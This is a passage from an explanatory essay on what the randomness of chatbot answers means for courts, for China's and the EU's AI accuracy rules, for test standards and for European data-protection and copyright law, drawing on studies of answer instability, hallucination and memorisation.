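| Model | Questions on which it was unstable | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
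| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Counting a model as unstable on a question when even one of 20 answers differs is a sensitive test. A model that sides with one party only 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of being counted as unstable. But a judge who asks only once cannot know whether the answer came from a 95–5 split or a 55–45 one. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. Some variation was to be expected because its temperature was fixed at 1.

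A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments. In one free-speech case, the legal test was whether a restriction went further than necessary, and the models' answers were yes in some runs and no in others. Reading one of these answers carefully would not have revealed the inconsistency, because the model could just as easily have produced a well-argued opinion for the other side.

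Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare this with a Virginia judge who lost his job for deciding a child custody case by tossing a coin. The comparison fits Claude and GPT-4o slightly less well, because they gave the same answer every time on most questions. Claude was by far the most stable of the three models, but only 53 per cent of its answers matched the courts' decisions. A very high figure was unlikely because the judges themselves disagreed. Still, Claude's results show why Newsom could not infer that a model's answer was correct because it was consistent.

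Consulting several models offers less protection than it seems to. The models agreed with one another on 70 to 79 per cent of answers, far more often than they agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the condensed versions of the cases may have favoured one side, or that similar training leads the models to similar answers. Under either explanation, agreement among three chatbots would be weaker evidence than agreement among three independent witnesses. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, however. All three were unstable on only 24, compared with about 12 expected by chance.

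### The same question in nine wordings

Newsom used the same wording throughout, so his experiment could not show how answers vary with wording. In their insurance study, Purushothama and colleagues put each of the 138 disputes to 15 models in nine wordings. Some wordings asked whether the policy covered the person, "yes or no" or "no or yes". Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that it did, or offered the two answers as options, in both orders. The rest used the phrase "not covered".

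The researchers read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first token instead of sampling answers, so randomness in sampling did not affect the result. All nine wordings led to the same judgment in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

That figure understates the consistency of the best model, GPT-4. It gave the same answer to all nine wordings in five of the 138 disputes, but to at least seven of them in 125. Some of the wordings would also be hard for a careful person to answer, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is not covered. Yet when the researchers left out the four wordings that most often produced an odd judgment, the models still gave unanimous answers in only a third of cases. A lawyer could exploit this by trying wordings until one produced a helpful answer and then showing the court ten consistent replies to it.

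The researchers also had judgments on the same disputes from more than 1,300 American speakers of English, about 30 for each dispute. They measured the match between models and people with R-squared, which is 0 if a model's probabilities have no linear relation to the share of people who thought the loss was covered, and 1 if the relation is perfect. The best result was 0.60, for GPT-4 with the plain "yes or no" question. With the most favourable cut-off between yes and no, GPT-4 predicted the majority view 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing "covered".

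In one insurance dispute, a sculptor fills a bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages the walls. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 favoured "covered" so strongly that repeating the question would have produced that answer nearly every time, but only 17 per cent of people agreed with it.

Most of the 15 models were small, few had much training beyond basic text prediction, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The choice was partly deliberate, because Newsom's argument relied on the enormous amount of text that models learn from. Newer models do better in some respects. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and others, in which GPT-5 was fairly robust to changes of wording when it reasoned before answering, but still matched people's judgments poorly. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o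 and suggests that more advanced models make fewer legal errors.

Reasoning has not removed the problem everywhere. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including some reasoning models, on constitutional arguments. The models labelled fewer than 70 per cent of the arguments correctly, and logically irrelevant features heavily influenced their judgments. The follow-up with GPT-5 matters most for Newsom's argument, because if a model gives the same answer to every wording and most people would give a different one, its consistency makes the error harder to notice.

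### A test with known answers

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman have defended the use of models in contract cases since 2024, and Newsom cited their work. Jonathan Choi tested five of their scenarios by having Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. He found that models' judgments depended considerably on the phrasing, the choice of model and how researchers processed the output. However, some paraphrases changed the wording substantially. Choi also measured how far the relative probability of the two answers moved, and a 15-point shift can leave the model's answer unchanged (from 95 to 80 per cent) or reverse it (from 55 to 40).

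Critics also objected that nobody can check a model's reading of a legal text, because there is no agreed correct answer. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, supplied one by hiding a term the parties had negotiated in a real contract, describing a situation in which it would matter, and asking readers what the term had been. Members of the public were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Practising lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time, and models 88 per cent. Different models with different prompts kept giving the same answer.

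This is good evidence that models can infer what a contract probably contained. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote parts of a contract, the models' predictions changed too, so they were not just repeating standard terms. The predictions were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60 per cent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, which was still better than every group of humans.

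Newsom, by contrast, had the full text of the sentencing guideline and wanted to know how the public would understand a phrase in it. Eric Martínez studied a question closer to this one. Purushothama and colleagues report that he used phrases from real cases and found that GPT-4's answers matched the majority view of laypeople 78 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent where that majority was clear. Martínez concluded that models can track public understanding at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues replied that judges should hesitate to rely on a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and does not reliably indicate when.

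They disagree mainly about the standard of comparison. A judge working alone with a dictionary is also sometimes wrong about ordinary usage, so a model could be an improvement without being reliable. But a judge's reasoning appears in an opinion that a higher court can review. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses judges' queries about ordinary meaning as an example of authority passing from people who answer to the public to model designers. It also warns that a model often gives one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones. Asking again may bring out the others, or it may produce the same meaning ten times in slightly different words.

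### How people react to ten answers

Newsom's change of heart resembles what some users felt when researchers showed them several answers at once. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, suspected that a single answer makes a chatbot look like an expert who knows the one right reply, and that seeing ten would reduce this impression. Each of their 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, considered one question using a single GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and ten answers with the similar passages highlighted. Questionnaires measured how much they trusted the system and how human it seemed.

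The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on either. With only 19 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect. The participants also had little tendency to see machines as human at the start, so there was little to reduce.

In interviews, people interpreted varied answers in opposite ways. One participant found them "very lifelike". Another said that a person asked something ten times will also keep to the main point but phrase it differently, which is close to Newsom's reasoning about speakers. A third saw answers that contradicted one another and concluded that the system had no idea what it was talking about.

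Consistent answers could mislead people as well. One participant said that if the main answer was always the same, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought that ten matching answers suggested a reliable source or database. Newsom also took a common core among the answers as a sign that they were correct, though he did not go as far as these participants.

One of the study's own questions shows that the common core of repeated responses can be wrong. The riddle was which of three women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, Clarissa is the youngest in hers, and both have brothers, so the answer is Clarissa. Of ten responses that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, who cannot have an elder brother, and some of those eight then contradict themselves.

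People can work out the answer to a riddle for themselves, but the ordinary meaning of a phrase depends on what other people think, and the direct way to learn that is to ask them. Purushothama and colleagues quote Chief Justice John Roberts, who suggested at a Supreme Court hearing that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions. In Deleon's case, pollsters could have described the robbery and asked whether he physically restrained the cashier. A chatbot could help draft the questionnaire by suggesting different readings of the phrase, and an unusual answer on the tenth run would be useful for that purpose.

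## Drafts that required freedom from error: China's generative AI rules and the EU AI Act

Judge Newsom could ignore an odd answer among ten because he was looking for what the answers had in common. But under a rule that China's internet regulator proposed in April 2023, a single false answer would have put a chatbot's provider in breach, because the draft required all generated content to be "true and accurate". The final version, in force since that August, requires providers to take measures that increase accuracy. The European Union (EU) made a similar change to its AI Act, whose first draft called for data sets "free of errors and complete".

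The wording of both drafts suggests that the people who wrote them thought developers could remove every error, but it does not prove this, because a legislature may demand perfection while knowing that nobody will achieve it.

### From "true and accurate" to "effective measures"

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, published its draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments for a month. The table compares the translation in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

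| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated content | Must be "true and accurate", and providers must take measures to prevent false information | Providers must take "effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure its veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Providers must take effective measures to increase these qualities |
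| Content that breaks the rules | Providers must filter it and, within three months, prevent the model from generating it again | Providers must promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension |

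In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng describe the change as a move from duties about outcomes to duties about conduct. *Full steam ahead*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, draws the same distinction. A false answer was enough to establish a violation under the draft, but under the final rules an inspector also has to look at what the company did to prevent false answers.

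The three-month rule changed in scope as well as timing. The draft rule covered any content that did not meet the requirements, including ordinary mistakes such as a wrong date for a battle. The final article covers only illegal content. Sun and Zeng write that providers now merely have to stop, remove and report such content, but the final article also requires them to correct the model by retraining it or by similar means. It drops the deadline and the requirement that the content never recur.

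The final rules kept some absolute bans, including those on incitement to subversion and other political content. They narrowed the draft's ban on all false information to "fake and harmful information", so a chatbot that gets the length of a river wrong no longer breaks the rule, though one that makes up a run on a bank probably does. Asia Times warned readers not to take the softer text as a sign that China was relaxing its oversight of AI.

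### Who objected, and why the text changed

Foreign analysts had thought the draft unworkable. In May 2023, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, criticized it for not precisely defining "true and accurate". A July paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. Inside China, a China Daily (2023) commentary warned during the consultation that the industry would probably bear heavy costs.

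The objections that probably influenced the rules came from Chinese companies and experts. Sun and Zeng report in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that industry representatives and lawyers doubted that anyone could ensure the authenticity of training data, since developers take much of it from the open internet and generate some of it with other models. Their later article names Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other companies, and research institutes affiliated with government bodies, among those whose views appear to have influenced the final text. The CAC approved that text internally on 23 May, 13 days after the consultation closed.

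MERICS's *China’s censors back down on generative AI* gives two reasons for the retreat. Domestic experts had called for major changes to the data guarantee, which would have been an enormous task to meet given the billions of pieces of data that go into a large model. China was also competing with the United States, whose export controls had made advanced chips harder to get, and strict rules threatened to slow Chinese companies further. Teng (2023) likewise reported that experts thought Beijing had diluted the rules to encourage domestic industry. Either reason would have led to the same edit, so we cannot tell from the edit whether the CAC had learned something about language models or had decided that the rule was too burdensome.

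In *平衡与发展*, a commentary on the final rules, the Chinese lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) interpreted the rules as more tolerant of a technology that was not yet mature. That reading is sensible, but "not yet mature" suggests that the errors will disappear as the technology develops. Newer models do make fewer errors on many kinds of question, but they still make some, and a company with ten times as many users can produce more false answers than before, even with a better model.

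### Why correcting one answer does not remove a behaviour

The draft's three-month rule would suit a website, where an editor can correct a bridge's opening date and the next reader sees the right one. A language model has no such page to edit, and the weights that produce the wrong date also affect its answers to other questions.

If a chatbot says that a bridge opened in 1998 when it actually opened in 1989, the provider can add a filter that blocks the sentence "The bridge opened in 1998". The filter will not catch "It has carried traffic since 1998", or a "no" when somebody asks whether the bridge was open in 1995. A broader filter that blocks every answer mentioning the bridge and 1998 would also block a true statement about repairs that year.

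Retraining is a deeper fix because it changes the model's weights. Engineers can collect questions about the bridge, pair them with correct answers and train the model until it gives the right date a much higher probability. This usually works on those questions and others like them, but less well when someone approaches the fact from another direction. Changing the weights can also make previously correct answers wrong, as Balachandran and colleagues found when they compared successive versions of the same models.

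Even successful retraining normally makes a false answer rarer rather than impossible. If retraining cuts the share of answers with the wrong date from 4 per cent to 0.01 per cent, then of every million people who ask, the number who see the error falls from 40,000 to 100. Most engineers would be pleased with that, but the company would still be in breach of a rule that providers must prevent "repeat generation", and any of those 100 people could prove it with a screenshot.

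### Why some false answers are hard to eliminate

A hallucination is a fluent but false statement from a model. Sampling causes some hallucinations, and a lower temperature makes those rarer, but it does not help when the model's most likely answer is false.

Adam Kalai and three colleagues explained a deeper cause in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A model can work out facts that follow a pattern, such as spellings or regular plurals, from other examples, but some facts are arbitrary. A person's name doesn't indicate their birthday, so a model that has seen the birthday only once in its training text has very little to learn it from. Kalai and colleagues argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model with only basic training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

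A model trained only on true sentences can still give false answers. It learns what a birthday looks like, and can then produce a plausible one for a person whose real birthday it has not learned. This is a problem for both the Chinese and the European drafts, because error-free data would not have produced error-free answers. Better data would still help, since models also repeat falsehoods that occur often in their training text.

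Kalai and colleagues do not think hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can decline to answer, but they argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 per cent chance of being right should guess, since guessing scores 0.2 points on average and declining scores zero. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess averages −0.6 points (0.2 − 0.8), so the model should decline.

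A chatbot that refused every question would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. A provider therefore has to decide how many wrong answers to accept for the sake of useful ones. An absolute duty of accuracy rules out that choice, and a company that took it literally would have to refuse many harmless questions.

### Europe's error-free data sets

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Article 10 of the proposal required the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The final Act of 2024 requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the system's intended purpose.

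The EU's member governments added the qualifying phrase in their negotiating position of December 2022. The Council, where those governments meet, explained that it had changed many of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on data quality, to make them more technically feasible and less burdensome. This explanation is clearer than any the Chinese government has published, and it implies that companies could not have met the original requirement in practice.

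The Commission expected imperfect outputs even though its 2021 proposal demanded perfect data. The final Act requires companies to test high-risk systems against "probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose, and Article 9 of the proposal already contained that phrase. Article 15 of the proposal called for an "appropriate level of accuracy", which allows for some errors. One recital, a passage that explains a law's aims, also qualified the data requirement by referring to the system's intended purpose.

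That demand had its own problems. Large data sets contain mistakes that nobody has time to find, and "complete" means little until someone specifies what the data should cover. Some errors are also useful. A program that reads handwritten application forms needs training on forms with spelling mistakes and crossings-out, and a test without them would overstate how well the program works.

The Act leaves companies to define their own thresholds before testing. A company might decide that its program may wrongly reject no more than 2 per cent of qualified applicants. An official checking whether the program met that threshold would also need to know how many qualified applicants the test included. China later specified both a sample size and a pass mark in writing.

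### China's test standard

The final Chinese rules require providers whose services could influence public opinion to register their algorithms. Sheehan reports in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that officials began to treat registration more like licensing, and withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. At first, companies and regulators worked out informally what was safe enough. A standards body published draft tests in October 2023 and issued the final version, TC260-003, in February 2024. An English version appears in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The standard's drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, as well as universities and government bodies.

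GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard with the same main figures, took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is a translation of it. The last column of the table below gives the 95 per cent margin of error for a model or data set that scores exactly the pass mark.

| What the tester checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the listed risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% | 1.9 points |
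| The model refuses questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% | 2.5 points |
| The model refuses questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% | 2.5 points |
| Training data contain none of the listed risks (checked by hand) | 4,000 items | At least 96% | 0.6 points |

These rules set the share of answers that may fail, so they allow for chance, which the "true and accurate" requirement did not. The two refusal tests also address the trade-off between safety and usefulness. A chatbot that refused everything would pass the first two tests but fail the third, whose questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups.

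The 90 per cent is the share of answers that contain none of 31 listed risks, which range from inciting separatism to age discrimination and breach of privacy, so it does not measure accuracy in general. "False and harmful information" is on the list, but ordinary inaccuracy counts only for certain services, such as medical information, and only if the content is grossly inconsistent with scientific knowledge or mainstream opinion. For everyday mistakes, the standard requires technical measures to reduce "erroneous content" but does not set a pass mark, as it does for content that worries the authorities more. The duty that began as "true and accurate" therefore still has no numerical threshold.

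The pass mark also applies to the model's output before any other processing. A provider can filter that output before the public sees it, so users may get bad answers less often than testers do.

### How much a pass proves

The margin of error comes from a short formula, in which p is the share of answers that pass and n is the number of questions:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p at 0.9 and n at 1,000, the margin is 1.96 × √0.00009, or about 1.9 percentage points. A model that scores 90 per cent could have a true pass rate from about 88 to 92 per cent. Quadrupling the sample to 4,000 questions would halve the margin.

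The formula treats the 1,000 questions as a sample from an unlimited supply, but the standard lets testers draw them from a bank of only 2,000. If the model always answers each question the same way, testing half the bank reduces the margin for the whole bank to about 1.3 points, but the margin stays at 1.9 if the result on every question is random. Both figures describe performance on the bank, which may differ from performance in use.

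Near the pass mark, luck has a large effect on which models pass. The next table uses the 1.9-point case.

| True pass rate | Chance of scoring at least 90% on 1,000 questions |
|---|---|
| 88% | 3% |
| 89% | 17% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 92% | 99% |

A model one point below the standard therefore has about a one-in-six chance of passing. TC260-003 allows providers to run the assessment themselves if senior managers sign the report. If a provider with an 89 per cent model ran five independent tests and reported only the best result, it would have about a 60 per cent chance of reporting a pass. A regulator could guard against this by requiring a record of every run or by drawing the questions itself.

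A regulator could also set the pass mark above the rate it wants. To be reasonably sure that a model's true rate was at least 90 per cent, it could require a score of about 92. Some models with a true rate of 91 per cent would then fail. No pass mark can rule out both failing models that meet the standard and passing models that don't, though a larger sample makes both mistakes less common.

### No failures in a thousand trials

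A perfect score looks like proof that a system meets an absolute standard, but a system that fails now and then can get through 1,000 trials without a failure. If its failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Statisticians commonly look for the failure rate at which a clean result would be only 5 per cent likely:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.003

After 1,000 trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

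A popular chatbot could easily give ten million answers in a day. At a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, 30,000 of them would be bad. An official who had watched the flawless test would probably be astonished by the complaints and might suspect the company of cheating or changing the model, although the same model could produce both results.

A tester would need about three million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that failures are rarer than one in a million. Software can run that many, but people cannot read them all, so another program has to judge most of the answers. That program also makes mistakes. If it misses one bad answer in ten, a result with no failures is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, but if it misses nearly all the bad answers of one kind, three million trials will reveal almost nothing about that kind.

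### Test questions and real questions

All these calculations assume that the test questions resemble the ones people ask. Most people ask chatbots about homework, recipes and emails, but the mixture of questions in the Chinese question bank is based on a list of risks. The bank must contain at least 50 questions for each of 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14, which together account for 1,130 of the 2,000 questions.

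A model that fails 10 per cent of such a test can therefore fail far less often in ordinary use. Suppose 1 per cent of real questions are sensitive, and the model fails on 10 per cent of those and on one in 10,000 of the rest. Ten million questions would produce 10,000 failures on sensitive subjects and 990 on others, an overall rate of 0.11 per cent. An official who applied the test result to all questions would expect a million bad answers instead of about 11,000.

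The test can also make a system look safer than it is. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only 20 on privacy, a random selection of 1,000 will contain about ten of them. A model that failed all ten could still pass with 99 per cent. Testing whether it protects privacy would require a separate pass mark for that risk and many more than ten questions.

Real users also do things that a question bank may leave out. They misspell words, invent slang, paste in long documents and argue with the chatbot for an hour. Some try hundreds of wordings until one gets past the model's training. The standard requires providers to update the bank at least once a month, which helps with new slang and new events but helps less with users who keep trying.

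Developers can also train their models on the test questions. The 2025 standard suggests that they build a bank of questions likely to produce risky answers, use it to improve the model and then test again. This is good engineering, but if the same questions appear in the official assessment, the score will overstate how well the model handles new ones. CSET's introduction to its translation raises a more basic doubt about whether the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements at all, given how fiercely Chinese companies are competing and how quickly they are releasing new models.

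### Absolute duties that legislators impose on purpose

The unqualified wording of the drafts may have been deliberate. Many legal systems use strict liability, which makes someone responsible for harm without proof that they were careless. A manufacturer may have to compensate a customer injured by a defective kettle even if it took every reasonable precaution. Legislators who pass such laws know that factories will always make some defective kettles. They want the manufacturer to bear the cost because it can spread the cost over all its sales and is in the best position to prevent defects.

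The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. If a company had to pay 50 yuan for each harmful false answer, 30,000 of them would cost it 1.5 million yuan, and it would have a reason to spend up to that amount on preventing them. The rule's designers would not need to believe that a company could prevent every such answer. The Chinese draft did something similar by making providers responsible as the producers of whatever their products generated.

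An absolute rule can also be useful to officials who don't intend to enforce it every time. If every provider breaks it, the regulator can choose which ones to punish. Sheehan adds that Chinese regulators often rush out a rule and revise it later, frequently as a deliberate strategy. The draft may have been an opening position that the CAC expected to soften.

Other parts of the draft fit strict liability less well. Its penalties began with warnings and orders to correct the problem, and did not rise with the number of false answers. The fine, of at most 100,000 yuan, was for providers who refused to make corrections or whose cases were serious. An order to correct a problem makes sense only if the provider can correct it. The three-month deadline and the requirement that providers "be able to ensure" the accuracy of their data rest on the same assumption, which would be unnecessary if the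 aim were only to make companies pay for errors.

Yet the draft also told providers to prevent excessive reliance on generated content and to help users understand it scientifically, which suggests that the drafters expected some of that content to be unreliable. Sun and Zeng noticed some technical sophistication in how the draft separated two phases of training, though they found one of its terms peculiar. The drafters seem to have known that models make mistakes and to have thought of each mistake as a fault that engineers could find and repair. The evidence for this inference, a translation of 21 short articles, is not strong.

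Evidence from outside the text is scarce. Sheehan says that the CAC has limited technical expertise and may consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single regulation. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a meeting at which CAC officials showed so little understanding of algorithms that staff from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, used metaphors and simplified language. But the meeting was about an earlier kind of algorithm, and the officials there may not have been involved in the 2023 draft.

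Drafting records would be much better evidence. They might include expert advice from before publication, comments from other ministries, and the drafters' replies to companies that called the rule impossible. A memo in which the drafters wrote that no model could comply, and that the CAC would act only in serious cases, would show that they knowingly chose an absolute duty. If they wrote instead that developers could prevent false answers by cleaning their data, that would show a misconception. Instructions to inspectors would also help, because officials who tell their staff how many false answers to tolerate understand that some will occur.

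According to Sheehan, most of this process takes place in private in China. The official question-and-answer document on the final rules, the Fushun government's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, repeats the new wording about accuracy without mentioning the old wording or explaining the change. The EU's records are far more open, and the best evidence in them is the proposal itself. The Commission wrote "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9, so it evidently knew that tests of AI produce rates. Legislators wrote Europe's duty to keep personal data accurate before language models existed, so they cannot have had any view of how such models work.

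## Outputs treated as stored records: European data protection and copyright rulings

Since 1995, European law has required personal data to be accurate. The current rules, in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also let people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected or erased. These rights suit a bank or a hospital, which keeps a file on each customer or patient. A chatbot that makes a false statement about someone may have no such file, and its next answer may be different. Judges in copyright cases face the related question of whether a model contains the songs and pictures it can reproduce.

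### A wrong birthday and an invented murder

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has complained twice about false statements by ChatGPT. The first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth the chatbot repeatedly got wrong. The group's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking all information about him.

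The second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, who had asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Holmen has never been accused of a crime, but he does have three sons with a similar age gap and comes from Trondheim, the town in the story. noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian data protection authority to order OpenAI to "delete the defamatory output" and to fine-tune its model (train it further) until it gave accurate results about him.

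The complaint describes a language model as calculating probabilities and displaying "the most likely results", which leaves out the random draw. It also quotes only one answer, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT produced the murder story. According to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, the site later asked the same question, got a harmless answer and concluded that OpenAI had changed the system. OpenAI had in fact released a model that searches the web, but one harmless answer was poor evidence of a change. If the murder story appeared in 20 per cent of the old model's answers, a single repeat would have missed it 80 per cent of the time.

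ChatGPT may have had information about Holmen's family, but it could also have produced the true details by coincidence. Suppose a model with no information about a man guesses his home town correctly one time in ten and the number of his sons one time in twenty. If the guesses are independent, both will be right for one in 200 of the men it invents stories about, and those men are the most likely to be alarmed and complain. An investigator could ask the original model about Holmen several hundred times and about made-up Norwegian names just as often. If Trondheim and three sons came up equally often for the made-up names, the details probably came from a general pattern.

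### What there is to correct or erase

One record of the murder story certainly exists, because Holmen's conversation was still available through a permanent link when he complained. OpenAI can delete that conversation like any other file, which would stop people from reading the old answer but would not change the probability that the model will write a similar one.

OpenAI also stores the text it uses for training. In June 2023 someone asked the company for a copy of all their personal data in that text, and later complained to the Dutch authority. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that the training text does not link information to particular identities, and that it has no index, like a search engine's, for finding a person in the text. The company said it could search for a specific identifier such as an email address,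 and found no instance of this person's, but that such a search cannot find every mention of someone. OpenAI promised to filter the person's verified data out of future training runs. The complainant did not respond to the Commission's last letter, and the Commission treated the case as settled.

Removing text in this way affects only models that the company trains afterwards. It would probably not help Holmen, because the murder story is unlikely to have been in the training text. It could also make some errors more common. Kalai and colleagues' work on hallucination uses a birthday the model has rarely seen as its standard example of a fact that a model gets wrong. If OpenAI removed every mention of Schrems's real birthday, a later model would have even less information about it and might still produce a date. Exercising his right to have his data erased could therefore make it harder for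 OpenAI to respect his right to have it accurate.

Fine-tuning has a different drawback. To teach a model the truth about Holmen, engineers would have to train it on statements about a private man who never wanted to be in the system. They could instead train it to answer that it has no reliable information when asked about people who rarely appear in its training data. This would make the false story rarer and also protect people who have not complained.

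OpenAI can also put a filter or a web search around the model, which changes what users see but not the weights. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that companies cannot just "hide" false information while still processing it internally, and warns that the incorrect data may remain in the model's "dataset". This treats an invented story as a stored record, though the story need not be in any dataset. The concern is still reasonable, because the tendency to invent such a story may remain, and the story could reappear in a product that uses the same model without web search. noyb also notes that OpenAI uses conversations for training by default, so a false answer could itself end up in the training text. It says Holmen cannot be absolutely sure the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. He could not be sure even then, because a newly trained model might invent another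 story about a name that rarely appears in its training data.

### What the regulators have decided

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. The taskforce took account of chance in its May 2024 report, writing that the system "may also produce biased or made up outputs" because of its "probabilistic nature", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can't be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance* reports that the taskforce also thought users would probably take the answers as accurate whether or not they were. The taskforce concluded that warning users is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* adds that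 OpenAI suggested people ask for erasure when correction was not technically feasible.

However, the taskforce called its views preliminary and did not say how rare a false statement about a person would have to be. The GDPR requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data. Which steps are reasonable could depend on how often the falsehood appears, how much harm it does and what it would cost to make it rarer.

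No European regulator has settled this for ChatGPT. Italy's authority restricted the service in March 2023, partly because of inaccurate answers, and in November 2024 it decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. Advant Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) lists violations that include training without a legal basis, inadequate privacy information and a lack of age checks, but not inaccuracy. The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 without considering any of these accusations. It held that the case belonged to Ireland, because EU rules give a company with a European base one lead regulator, and OpenAI had gained recognition for its Irish subsidiary before Italy imposed the fine. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no other European authority had by then published a final enforcement decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

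Both of noyb's complaints have also gone to Ireland. *Artificial Intelligence*, noyb's list of its cases, showed the one about Schrems's birthday as still pending in October 2026, and noyb still listed Holmen's as pending in November. Canada has moved faster. PPC Land (2026) reports that four Canadian regulators found in May 2026, after investigating seven issues including accuracy, that OpenAI had broken privacy laws in developing and launching ChatGPT.

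### Hamburg's model without personal data

If a model contains personal data, people may have rights over the model as well as its answers. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection concluded in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that models do not contain personal data. Software splits the name Mia Müller into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". The model holds learned relationships between tokens rather than an entry for her. These make "ller" more likely to follow "Mü" than "he", which would spell *Mühe*, the German for "effort". The model uses these relationships to write each answer anew instead of retrieving a stored one.

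Hamburg concluded that people could demand access, correction and erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. It also concluded that a company could lawfully use a model even if the developer had broken data protection law while training it.

Hamburg's account describes a model better than the database picture does, but it considers tokens a few at a time. A single letter contains no information about anybody either, yet a page of letters can. To find out whether a model has retained a whole passage, one has to multiply the probabilities of its tokens:

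probability of a passage = probability of its first token × probability of the second, given the first × … and so on to the last

The table applies this to a passage of 50 tokens, roughly two sentences, assuming for simplicity that every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Chance of the exact passage in one try | Average number of tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 2 |
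| 95% | 8% | 13 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 50% | About 1 in 10¹⁵ | About 10¹⁵ |

For ordinary prose that a model has not seen before, even the last row would be optimistic. So if a model reproduces a distinctive passage of this length word for word, coincidence is not a serious explanation. Researchers say the model has memorised the passage. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that training has left a strong enough imprint on the weights for someone to extract the passage, or get the model to reproduce it. They caution that "memorisation" is a technical term and does not mean learning as a student does for an exam. Most of what a model writes is not memorised, although it may resemble many things in the training text.

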